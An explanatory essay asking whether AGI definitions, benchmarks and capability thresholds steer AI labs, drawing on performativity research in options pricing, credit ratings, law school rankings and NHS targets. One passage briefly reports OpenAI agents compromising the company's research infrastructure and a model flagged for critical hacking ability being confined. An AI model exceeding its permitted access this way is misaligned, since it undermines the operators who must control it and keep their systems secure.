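# Do definitions and benchmarks of general AI capability steer what AI labs build and report?

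## What does it mean for a definition or a benchmark to be performative?

A description is performative when people's use of it changes the thing it describes. In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it would have an AI "research intern" by September 2026. By March 2026, it was refocusing its research on the larger goal of building a fully automated researcher (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). On September 6, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had reached the intern goal, based on its own measurements.

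The goal may have changed what OpenAI built, or it may only have given a name and a date to something OpenAI was already building. The same doubt applies to definitions of general intelligence, published tests and official danger levels. These are meant to describe AI systems, but companies also train toward them, argue over their wording and write safety reports around them, and any of this can change the systems or the reports.

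### Where the idea comes from

The word "performative" comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who explained it in a BBC radio talk in 1956. MacKenzie and Bamford retell the talk in *Counterperformativity*. A bridegroom who says "I do" is entering into a marriage rather than reporting on one, and his words are neither true nor false. They work only if both partners are free to marry and someone with the authority to marry them conducts the ceremony. Otherwise they misfire.

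The American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) had already described a related mechanism in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his example, depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank cannot pay, and they ruin the bank by rushing to withdraw their money, which makes the rumour true.

In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon applied Austin's term "performative" to economics, which he thought helped shape markets as well as describe them. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, wrote in *Is Economics Performative?* (2006) that to call economics performative is to argue that "it does things". His test case was the Black–Scholes model of option prices, which he and Yuval Millo, in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, credited with helping to create the market it described.

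Not everyone accepts extending Austin's term "performative" to models. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that saying "I promise" constitutes a promise, whereas a model changes a market only through a long chain of people who learn it, believe it and act on it. Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, answers that Austin counted the effects of words on their hearers among the things people do with words, so the wider use is legitimate if one specifies the effect.

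Both relations occur at AI labs. When a company's policy defines a "high risk" model as one the company has classified that way, the decision constitutes the model's status, much as the vow constitutes the marriage. Whether the decision leads anyone to train or guard the model differently is a causal question that needs evidence.

### What the labs measure with

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of cognitive work. OpenAI's charter defines it by the ability to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades systems from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) argues that such definitions give engineers no clear direction, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that definitions based on performance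 leave open which tests to run, how to combine the results and which humans to compare with. Definitions this loose can hardly steer anybody until someone turns them into tests, and the choices made in designing those tests may influence AI development more than the definitions do.

AI models are usually tested with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. A benchmark is less reliable than a ruler because it measures abstract qualities indirectly and without an agreed unit. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots. More than half used a contested definition of the quality they were meant to measure, or no definition, and nearly half came with neither evidence nor argument that they measured it. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to full marks that it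 no longer separates them.

During a test, a model runs inside a harness, the software that controls what information the model gets and keeps and what actions it can take. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses, so a score always measures the model and the harness together.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a lab or a law requires extra safeguards or reporting. Labs set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, published policies that tie each threshold to safeguards, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the test results and the lab's judgement of the risks. Proposals to improve these documents tend to consider one model or one evaluation at a time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) faults these proposals for leaving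 out the feedback that arises once companies compete on the results.

### Four grades of performativity

In 2006 MacKenzie sorted performativity by how much the use of an economic model accomplishes. His definitions carry over to AI with little change.

The weakest grade, generic performativity, requires only that participants or regulators use the definition or benchmark. A lab that prints a benchmark score in a launch announcement meets this requirement, whether or not the benchmark affected what the lab built. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, warns against being impressed by performativity at this level, because markets, like all social practices, consist of what people do, which makes the claim that they are performative almost automatically true.

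Performativity is effective when using a definition or benchmark makes a difference. On August 7, 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that an OpenAI model called Astra might have "critical" hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI confined it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, OpenAI reports, the computing allotted to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2 percent. The allotment to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss. So the threshold apparently shifted work from Astra to other models without changing the total much. But OpenAI might have confined Astra even without the threshold. It had already tightened security on July 20, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it doesn't mention a threshold in its account of that decision.

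Ortmann finds the "effective" grade hard to pin down. A market consists of traders, so a trader who adopts a new model has already changed the market a little. Likewise, a lab that adds a benchmark to its routine has already changed its routine. The grade can distinguish anything only if it requires an effect beyond the running of the test, whether on the training data, the budget, the finished model or the verdict on its risks. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach top scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. That spending counts as an effect of the benchmark even if the underlying model is no more capable than before.

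Some effects also change how accurate the description is. In the self-confirming case, which MacKenzie named "Barnesian" after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using the model makes the world fit it better. The benchmarks in use at any time describe what AI is good at. If labs work on the abilities that are tested and neglect the rest, systems end up strong in just those areas, and the description becomes more accurate. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests something similar, that AI systems' inability to keep learning over long periods may persist partly because there is no strong benchmark for it. That is possible, but continual learning may also just be hard, which would explain both the slow progress and the missing benchmark.

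In the self-undermining case, which MacKenzie calls "counterperformativity", using a model makes the world fit it less well. Merton had noted this possibility in a footnote on the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because it changes how people behave. MacKenzie and Bamford reserve the term for cases in which using the model actively undermines its assumptions, so a poor fit alone does not qualify.

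ARC-AGI may be an example. Its puzzles are easy for people and are meant to test how a system handles unfamiliar problems, so the test works only while the puzzles stay unfamiliar. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of the competition built on the puzzles, judges that a new form of "overfitting" (success that comes from familiarity with a particular kind of test) now helps models to solve them. The organisers could not say how much it helps, but concluded that the design had to change. If labs trained on similar material because the competition was prominent, the test's success reduced the unfamiliarity it depends on.

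### Prediction, Goodhart's law and cheating

Most predictions are not performative. In Merton's example, astronomers' forecasts of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. Similarly, a forecast of AI progress that no one at a lab reads or hears about does not affect that progress.

Other predictions affect what they predict. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, describe a prosecutor's office that ranks its cases by a computed score. The ranking determines which witnesses the office interviews, and so helps determine which cases succeed. Machine-learning researchers write θ for the predictive model in use and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once people act on its output. In ordinary machine learning, the data do not depend on θ. When they do, a developer can predict well either by fitting the data more closely or by pushing the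 world toward data that are easier to fit. The strength of the effect is how much D(θ) changes when θ changes, and *Performative Prediction* (2023) proposes using it to measure the predictor's power. On this view, a benchmark that shifts one line of a training budget and one that redirects a company are both performative, but to different degrees.

Goodhart's law is a narrower idea. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, each choosing the monetary measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to use it for control. In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous throwaway line based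 on limited observation. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) treat the law as a family of distinct failures that share a name.

Goodhart's law predicts that a measure will become a less reliable guide to what it stands for. Performativity covers any change that using the measure brings about, including welcome ones. If a reading test leads a lab to build a model that reads better, the test has been performative and still tracks reading ability. Goodhart adds that once authorities have committed themselves to a target, they have a motive to report success and may overlook manipulation by those they regulate in order to do so. This is relevant to any lab that grades its progress toward its own goals.

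Performativity also differs from cheating, in which a lab deceives its readers by inventing a score or knowingly training on leaked answers. A benchmark can distort research without anyone reporting a false number. In *On Benchmarks*, Vivalt expects social science researchers to avoid awkward benchmarks, report only the favourable ones among several they tried, define a task narrowly while interpreting the result broadly, and drift toward topics where no benchmark exists. Some of these practices are shabby, but every figure in the resulting papers could be correct.

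### What would have happened otherwise?

All this turns on a counterfactual. What would the lab have built, or reported, had the definition or benchmark not existed?

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) shows why the counterfactual matters. Suppose a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted, and the pupil does well. The belief may have caused the success through better teaching, or the teacher may simply have recognised talent. Both cases look the same in the classroom, so telling them apart requires knowing whether the pupil would have done worse had the teacher thought the pupil mediocre. Similarly, a lab that already plans to sell coding agents will naturally favour a coding benchmark. Its scores and its product then improve together, but the benchmark may not have influenced what the lab built.

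Biggs adds that in a true self-fulfilling prophecy, at least some of those involved do not realise that their own belief produced the result. Most AI cases fail this condition. OpenAI, for example, knew that it was trying to build a research intern. A goal that a company sets and then meets is ordinarily just a plan, and it is evidence of performativity only to the extent that defining or announcing it changed the plan.

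Experiments settle such questions best. Researchers can tell teachers that randomly chosen pupils show special promise, then compare those pupils' results with other pupils' at the end of the year. Nobody can randomly assign benchmarks to a handful of AI companies, so the evidence has to be rougher. Goodhart's observation is a useful model. The oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 could have upset any monetary relationship, but the breakdowns seemed worst among the measures that central banks had chosen as targets, and the other measures served as a crude control group. For AI, the nearest equivalents are to compare abilities that have a prominent test with abilities that don't, or a lab's conduct before and after a rule changed. The right comparison is usually with another test rather than with no tests at all. If ARC-AGI had never existed, some other puzzle set might have taken its place,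 and only the difference between the two would count as ARC-AGI's influence.

Calling a definition or benchmark performative also requires saying what changed. A team that included MacKenzie reviewed 3,532 works on performativity in *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines* (2026) and found the term used so broadly that they went back to asking what changed. For AI measures, there are three outcomes to distinguish. The systems may get better at the ability being measured, which is real improvement. The score may rise by more than the ability does, which is score inflation. Or someone may alter the definition, tasks, harness or pass mark, in which case the measure has changed and the old and new figures are no longer comparable.

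Suppose that after a coding benchmark appears, the best score on it rises from 40 to 70. The same models rise only from 40 to 50 on an audit test, which is a second test of the same ability that nobody was rewarded for passing. If the two tests are equally hard, about ten points of the benchmark gain are real improvement and twenty are inflation. The benchmark did not cause all ten points of real improvement, since models would have improved somewhat without it. And if its maintainers removed faulty tasks along the way, part of the other twenty may come from that change to the test rather than from inflation.

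*Measuring the Machine* (2026) would reject this exercise, or at least its vocabulary, because it holds that benchmarks do not reveal capability directly but "construct it through particular task definitions". If no ability exists apart from the test, no score can overstate it. The audit test is also a construction, but someone who wants working code still learns something about the original test when the two supposedly measure the same skill and their scores differ by twenty points.

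## What did studies of finance find?

The most detailed evidence that describing something can change it comes from financial markets, where researchers can compare a formula with prices recorded before and after traders started using it. The best-known case is options pricing in Chicago after 1973. Mortgage debt ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are a closer parallel to AI benchmarks, because banks designed products to earn a particular rating.

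### How the formula prices an option

An option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to trade an asset at a fixed price, called the strike price. A call is an option to buy, and a put is an option to sell. Suppose a share costs $100 and a trader buys a call with a strike price of $100, usable only on a date one year away. If the share costs $130 on that date, the trader can buy it for $100 and gain $30. If it costs $80, the trader lets the call lapse and loses only what the call cost.

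Economists in the 1960s had formulas for the value of a call, but these required numbers that nobody knew how to measure, such as the return investors expected on the share. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (the son of the sociologist who wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies) got round the problem in the early 1970s by working out what it would cost to copy the option's payoff with shares and borrowed money. For a call on a share that pays no dividends, the result is:

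C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here C is the price of the call, S the current share price, K the strike price, T the time to expiry in years and r the riskless interest rate. The share's volatility, σ, measures how widely its price tends to swing over a year. N(d) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below d, ln is the natural logarithm, and e is about 2.718.

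For the call above, with an interest rate of 5 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, d₁ = 0.07/0.2 = 0.35 and d₂ = 0.15. A table of the bell curve gives N(0.35) = 0.6368 and N(0.15) = 0.5596. The first term of the formula is $63.68 and the second is $53.23, so the call should cost $10.45.

The seller of the call can also use those two terms to hedge. Someone who sells the call for $10.45 can borrow $53.23 and buy 0.6368 of a share for $63.68. If the share then rises by a dollar, the seller gains about 64 cents on the shareholding and loses about the same on the call. The right holding changes as the share price moves and expiry approaches, so the seller has to keep adjusting it. If the adjustments are continuous and free, the seller ends up with exactly what the holder of the call is owed. Anyone who could sell the call for $12 would therefore make $1.55 without risk. Trading on such gaps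 is called arbitrage, and it should push the price back toward $10.45.

Black and Scholes assumed that the share price moves randomly in small steps, that changes in its logarithm follow the bell curve, and that its volatility is constant. They also assumed that trading costs nothing, that traders can borrow any amount at the riskless rate, and that they can sell borrowed shares without penalty. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) points out that these assumptions about market conditions were wildly unrealistic in 1973. Commissions were high everywhere, and a Federal Reserve rule known as Regulation T barred investors from buying shares entirely on credit.

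Traders can look up every number in the formula except volatility, but they can run the formula backwards to calculate volatility from the option's price. If the call actually trades at $12, the volatility that produces this price is about 24 percent, which traders call the implied volatility. Because volatility is a property of the share, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility. A graph of implied volatility against strike price should therefore be a flat line, and researchers used this as the main test of the model.

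### Fit and misfit in Chicago

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on April 26, 1973, shortly before Black and Scholes's paper was published. They had already tested their option-pricing formula against a broker's diaries from New York's informal options market and found only a rough fit, with sellers generally getting better prices than the formula implied. Scholes's student Dan Galai then found that early prices in Chicago were even further from the formula than those in New York. By the second half of the 1970s, MacKenzie reports, the discrepancies were too small to matter economically.

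The most thorough tests came from Mark Rubinstein, a financial economist who had traded options. He obtained the exchange's electronic records, but even these didn't contain a single "real" price to compare with the formula. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) repeats his example of Polaroid shares, which apparently stayed at $37.50 while the same call traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50. Rubinstein averaged such trades and left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day, when other pressures distorted prices. MacKenzie considers this sensible but notes that it relies on a view of how a market "naturally" behaves.

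On these tests, the formula fitted Chicago prices from 1976 to 1978 well by the standards of social science, although calls close to expiry with strike prices above the current share price still cost more than it predicted. The fit improved further in the early 1980s, when exchanges introduced options on whole stock indices.

On October 19, 1987, the S&P 500 index of American shares fell about 20 percent, and futures on it (contracts to trade the index later at a set price) fell 29 percent. Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein later calculated that, under the model's assumption about price movements, a fall that large in the futures had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. After the crash the flat line tilted, because options with low strike prices, including the puts that protect investors against a large fall, now had higher implied volatilities than the rest. This pattern, which traders call the volatility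 skew, has lasted.

Some skew is reasonable if crashes are more common than the bell curve implies, but the actual skew is too large for this to explain fully. MacKenzie tentatively suggests that the skew is a collective defence. The 1987 crash nearly bankrupted a chain of market makers (traders who stand ready to buy and sell), which could have destroyed the exchanges. Higher prices for crash protection compensate those who would have to pay out in the next crash.

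### How traders moved prices toward the formula

*Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo's 2003 study of the exchange, argues that the theory succeeded because traders used it in arbitrage and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate.

Traders first needed a way to use the formula on a crowded floor, where they made deals by shouting and hand signals. They couldn't bring computers, and most found programmable calculators a few seconds too slow. Each month, Black computed theoretical prices for every option on the American exchanges and sold the printed sheets to subscribers. As MacKenzie recounts in *Is Economics Performative?*, sheets for 100 shares cost $300 a month in 1975, and a basic service for one share cost $15. Traders often rolled a sheet into a tight cylinder so they could see the line they needed with a quick squint.

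A trader could use the sheets without understanding the mathematics or believing in it. MacKenzie argues that a model built into procedures and devices can affect a market even if its users doubt it or have never heard of it.

Many traders used the sheets for a strategy called spreading. Suppose two options on the same share have the same expiry date, but one has an implied volatility of 24 percent and the other 20 percent. A trader sells the first, which is relatively expensive, and buys the second, which is relatively cheap. The two positions offset much of each other's risk. If enough traders do this, the first option's price falls and the second's rises, so their implied volatilities converge. Spreading therefore reduced the same discrepancies that Rubinstein was measuring, which makes it much better evidence than the fact that traders knew the model.

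The formula also affected the rules on borrowing. Regulators let market makers finance their hedges entirely with borrowed money if they held close to the number of shares the formula prescribed. Traders who followed the model could then borrow without the usual restriction, as the model had assumed. The formula helped make options respectable too. Before the exchange opened, its founders faced suspicion that options were a form of gambling. The exchange's lawyer, Burton Rissman, told MacKenzie that after Black–Scholes "I never heard the word 'gambling' again in relation to options."

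Other changes in the market also made the assumptions of the Black-Scholes model more realistic, but had less to do with the formula. Better technology reduced the cost of trading, and free-market economists and their allies campaigned against restrictions on markets generally. Both might have had the same effect without the formula.

The 1987 crash may also have been an effect of option theory. In the 1980s many institutions bought "portfolio insurance", which uses the theory to limit losses by selling as prices fall. One fund's sales barely affect the market, but sales by many funds can push prices down further and trigger more sales, producing the sudden jumps that the model rules out. MacKenzie and Bamford treat the crash as their main example of hedging that undermines a model's assumptions. But in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie concludes that it seems impossible to determine how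 much portfolio insurance worsened the crash. The evidence for a self-undermining effect in 1987 is therefore weaker than the evidence for a self-confirming effect in the 1970s.

### Credit ratings as targets

Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade debt by how likely it is to be repaid, with AAA as the top grade. Many pension funds and banks prefer or need highly rated debt, so a better grade lets an issuer borrow more cheaply.

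In the years before 2008, banks learned to structure debt so that it would get high credit ratings. They pooled thousands of mortgages and divided the income into slices called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first, so the top tranche was safe unless losses were very large. Banks then pooled lower tranches from many such deals and divided the new pool into tranches too, creating a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. Most of a CDO could earn an AAA rating even though none of the debt in it had one.

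Whether the top tranche deserved its rating depended on how likely the bonds were to default together. Suppose a pool holds ten bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if at least four default. If the defaults are independent, the tranche loses money about 1.3 percent of the time. If the bonds all default together or not at all, it loses money 10 percent of the time, even though each bond is no riskier than before.

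Analysts often used a formula called the Gaussian copula to model how likely bonds were to default together. It gives each bond a random score from a bell curve, and the bond defaults if its score falls below a cut-off based on its own default risk. A single number often sets the correlation between scores, and the higher it is, the more defaults cluster. A modest change in that number could determine whether a tranche qualified as AAA.

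MacKenzie studied the episode in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011), using documents and 87 interviews, most of them oral histories. He found that the agencies evaluated these CDOs in two stages. One group rated the mortgage tranches, and a separate group used those ratings as inputs in rating the CDO. Banks could profit from the gap between the two procedures. They knew the agencies' methods, so they could adjust a pool until it just qualified. Among tranches with the same rating, they also had reason to choose those that paid the most interest, which were often the ones other investors trusted least.

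Designing products around the rating inflated ratings, and in MacKenzie's account it also helped to remove a safeguard that had made them informative. Specialist investors had previously bought the lower mortgage tranches, and they had reason to check the loans because they would lose money first. CDOs displaced them as buyers. With fewer people checking, lenders could pass on worse loans, while the rating agencies still relied on default records from when the checks were in place.

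The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. But this figure can't show how much of the failure came from issuers designing securities to get high ratings. House prices fell across the country, and many securities would have lost their rating even if nobody had tried to exploit the agencies' methods.

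MacKenzie and Taylor Spears studied the use of the Gaussian copula in investment banks in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (2014). Many of the modellers they interviewed were well aware of the formula's flaws. Banks kept using it partly because it gave different departments a common language and allowed traders to book profits on their deals. So a measure can organise what people do even when the experts among them don't believe it.

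Options traders made money by finding gaps between the formula's prices and market prices, and their trades tended to close those gaps. Banks that built CDOs, however, had an incentive to widen the gap between the rating and the risk, because they profited from it. An AI lab that wants good publicity may be closer to the bank's position than to the trader's.

### Did the market simply become more efficient?

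The obvious rival explanation for the Chicago results is that Black and Scholes found the correct way to price options, and traders gradually learned it. Prices would then have moved toward the formula because it was right, and performativity would not be needed to explain the change.

MacKenzie replies that market prices fit the Black–Scholes formula less well after 1987. If the formula had simply been correct, traders who had learned it should have kept using its prices. This is a good answer to the claim that Black–Scholes prices are always right, but it doesn't rule out a more flexible version of the rival explanation. Traders may have learned in the 1970s that the formula was better than their old rules of thumb, and then learned in 1987 that it left out crashes. On that view, prices became more accurate both times.

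Spreading shows that the model affected prices. But prices might have ended up in roughly the same place if traders had used something else, since economists also expect arbitrage to correct mistakes in an efficient market.

*Option Markets Implied Volatility* (Mixon, 2009) gives reasons to think that much about option trading would have been the same without the Black-Scholes model. Mixon compares modern option prices with nineteenth-century ones and finds that traders in both periods behaved in broadly similar ways, including by producing a volatility skew. He argues that the opening of exchanges directly caused the boom in option trading, while the model played a supporting role by refining valuation and hedging methods that traders already used. The mathematician Edward Thorp, for example, was trading on a formula very close to Black and Scholes's in 1967, six years before the Chicago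 exchange opened.

Some of Mixon's findings fit MacKenzie's account, however. Mixon finds that prices moved much closer to the model's in the modern period. If a skew was already normal in the nineteenth century, the nearly flat line of the late 1970s was the exception, as one would expect if traders were temporarily imposing a model on the market. The evidence supports the claim that Black–Scholes changed option prices, but not the stronger claim that it was the only reason they moved closer to the model's.

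### Is "performativity" the wrong word?

Mäki objects instead to the word "performativity", which he says blurs the difference between constituting something, as a promise does, and causing it. He grants that economic theories have consequences, and sets aside whether MacKenzie's evidence is good. He also notes that a promise to pay 100 euros is a promise to pay all of it, whereas MacKenzie requires only that the market become more like the model.

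Mäki asks whether physics "performs" bridges by MacKenzie's definitions. Engineers use physics and it makes a difference, but nobody finds it helpful to put it that way. However, trading on Black–Scholes made the model more accurate, while building a bridge doesn't make the laws of physics any more accurate. That feedback deserves a name, whether or not "performs" is the right word for it.

Still, Mäki is right that the word "performed" can make a causal claim sound as though it needs no proof. MacKenzie treats his own claim as one about historical causes, which evidence can inform but not settle. His argument would lose very little if he replaced "performed" with "helped to cause" throughout.

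### Can a false theory make itself true?

In *Economics Language and Assumptions* (2005), Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton made the bolder claim that people can come to accept a theory regardless of its accuracy, build it into institutions, norms and everyday language, and so make it come true. For example, managers who assume that employees are selfish may watch them closely and pay only for measured output. Employees may then stop doing anything that isn't measured, which seems to prove the managers right.

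Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss objected in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics* (2009) that human nature and objective reality limit what a theory can bring about. They argued that successful theories catch on largely because they already capture something true. Ferraro and colleagues replied that a theory can change how people act even if it wasn't true beforehand.

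MacKenzie accepts a limit of the kind Felin and Foss describe. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, he rejects the idea that any formula would have worked if eminent enough people had proposed it. Suppose Black and Scholes had made an algebraic mistake that halved their prices. The call in the example above would have sold for about $5.20, though its payoff costs $10.45 to copy. Other traders could have bought it, hedged it and kept the difference, and anyone selling at the formula's price would have lost money until they stopped using the formula. Healy places this "any formula" claim at one end of a scale and the trivial truth that people make markets at the other, with the interesting cases in between.

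The dispute looks less stark when we consider who gains from exposing an error. In an options market, traders profit from doing so, and quickly. Inside a company, there may be nobody who gains by showing that the managers are wrong about human nature, so a false belief can last much longer and shape behaviour more. Even so, the founding of the Chicago exchange fits poorly with the view that economics turns people into the selfish agents of its models. It took a great deal of unpaid work by members, which MacKenzie compares to donating blood, and perfectly selfish traders would have left that work to others.

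AI benchmarks probably fall between these settings. A customer who finds that a high-scoring model does poor work can buy another one, and a rival lab may point out the problem. But nobody can trade against a misleading score the way an arbitrageur trades against a misleading price.

### What a finance-grade claim requires

The option studies suggest that to show that a measure changed its subject, researchers need evidence of how well it fit both before and after people adopted it. Without the early New York and Chicago tests, Rubinstein's results would have shown only that the formula worked. The tests also have to be comparable, which is difficult when even the price of a Polaroid option depends on which trades are counted.

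To support the claim, researchers also have to trace how the measure reached a particular user and how that user's actions produced the change. Black's price sheets and the practice of spreading provide such a mechanism because they explain why implied volatilities in particular should have converged. Researchers also have to examine other possible causes. The Chicago evidence is good but incomplete on this point, since cheaper trading, the new exchange and ordinary learning all tended to produce the same change as the model. The ratings case has a well-traced mechanism, but the housing crash makes its before-and-after comparison much harder to interpret.

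Comparable evidence for an AI benchmark would include results on the benchmark and on audit tests from before and after labs adopted it. It would also include documents or testimony showing that the benchmark changed training or spending, and an estimate of how much models would have improved without it. Labs rarely publish that much. The most useful evidence may resemble the borrowing exemption for Chicago's market makers, in which a written rule referred to the model's hedge ratio and changed what traders were allowed to do.

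## What did studies of rankings, school tests and public targets find?

Nobody makes money by correcting a wrong figure published by a hospital or school, and the managers who supplied the figure may keep their jobs because of the error. Researchers in education and health care have therefore spent decades working out how much of a rise in scores reflects real improvement. They have found genuine gains, preparation aimed narrowly at the measure, and fraud, sometimes in the same programme.

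In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people face to corrupt the number, and the more likely it is to damage the activity it was meant to track. This claim, now called Campbell's law, goes further than Goodhart's law because it predicts damage to the activity as well as to the measure. One of Campbell's examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the answers to particular test questions, so the scores no longer showed how much pupils had learned, and the pupils presumably missed some useful lessons.

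### How a ranking changed American law schools

*U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the effects in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a book that draws on more than 200 interviews with deans, other staff and students. Reactivity means that people or organisations change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. Espeland and Sauder attribute it to two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration.

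Law school rankings are self-fulfilling partly because they affect reputation. Surveys of academics, lawyers and judges made up about 40 percent of a school's score, but nobody knows every law school well, so some of those surveyed relied on earlier rankings. A small or accidental difference in rank one year could then become a difference in reputation the next. Applicants also used the ranking to choose between offers. A school that slipped a few places could lose some of its strongest applicants, which would reduce its average entrance score and make the lower rank look deserved.

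Commensuration means turning different qualities into amounts of one thing. A law school that trains public defenders and one that trains corporate lawyers have different aims, but the ranking puts both on one list. This makes it easy to compare the schools and to ignore whatever the formula leaves out. A dean who could once say that the school was different from its rivals now has to explain why it ranks below them.

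Law schools worked backwards from the ranking formula to find the measures they could most easily change. Admissions offices gave more weight to the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, and moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores. Some steered weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose students' scores did not count in the ranking at the time. Schools spent money on brochures for the people who filled in the reputation survey. Some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs around the date used for the ranking's employment figures.

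Interviews are good evidence of how a measure affects decisions, as when an admissions officer describes rejecting an applicant to protect the school's average. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect is, since law schools competed for high scorers before 1990 and a dean may find it convenient to blame a magazine for an unpopular choice. Espeland and Sauder also looked at business schools, which several publications rank. A business school could do badly on one list and well on another, and its administrators seemed to feel less pressure than those at law schools. Having one dominant ranking probably made the effect on law schools stronger, though the two kinds of school also differ in other ways.

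### Did English hospitals get faster?

From 2001 the English Department of Health gave each organisation in the National Health Service (NHS) a public star rating. The rating summarised about 50 kinds of target, but a few mattered most, mainly those about waiting times. Managers of organisations with poor ratings risked public shame and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet production planning.

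The reported gains were large. In 2002, 23 percent of patents spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments. By spring 2004, only 5.3 percent did, although more patients were coming in. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40 percent. Within a year after the target became central to their star ratings, the worst service reached nearly 70 percent.

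Some of this might have happened anyway, but Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar health services without star ratings and had longer waits. In March 2003, almost nobody on English waiting lists for planned hospital treatment had waited more than a year, compared with 10 percent of patients in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. Funding and goals were broadly similar in England and Wales, according to LSE, the university where Bevan works, yet by 2002 waits had fallen in England and risen in Wales. The other three countries also had an ambulance target and missed it by wide margins. So the penalties attached to the targets seem to have mattered more than the targets themselves.

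However, all these figures came from records kept by the organisations under pressure. The National Audit Office found that nine NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

Patient surveys provided a check on official waiting times that hospitals did not control. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of surveyed patients reported waits that short. Two years later the official figure was 96 percent and the survey figure was 77 percent. If patients misjudge their waits by about the same amount each year, the eight-point rise still indicates real improvement. The remaining gap suggests that the official record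 overstated how good the service had become.

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because the government had never systematically audited the data. Three years later, in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) argued that they had not and that care had really improved. Both conclusions can be true, because care can improve without anyone knowing by how much.

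### Bunching just inside a threshold

The NHS inspectorate found that some ambulance services recorded a spike in the number of responses at the eight-minute limit and very few just after it. Response times normally form a smooth curve, with slightly fewer calls in each successive minute after the most common times, and nothing about traffic or medicine changes at exactly eight minutes. The inspectorate also found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit.

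The size of such a spike gives a rough estimate of how many records someone changed. Suppose a service answers 1,000 urgent calls and records 100 response times of six to seven minutes and 70 of nine to ten. A straight line between those two figures predicts 90 responses of seven to eight minutes and 80 of eight to nine.

| Response time | Expected calls | Recorded calls |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7 minutes | 620 | 620 |
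| 7 to 8 minutes | 90 | 130 |
| 8 to 9 minutes | 80 | 40 |
| Over 9 minutes | 210 | 210 |

There were 40 more calls than expected just inside the time limit and 40 fewer than expected just outside it. If someone moved those 40 calls inside the limit, the service actually reached 71 percent of patients in time and missed its target, although it reported 75 percent and passed.

Bunching shows that people responded to the target, but not how they did it. Ambulance crews might have driven faster on calls where they were about to miss the target, which would produce the same table. Emergency departments had a milder peak at four hours, some of which may reflect staff hurrying to treat patients close to the limit. Researchers would need dispatch logs or other independent records to distinguish faster service from rewritten times.

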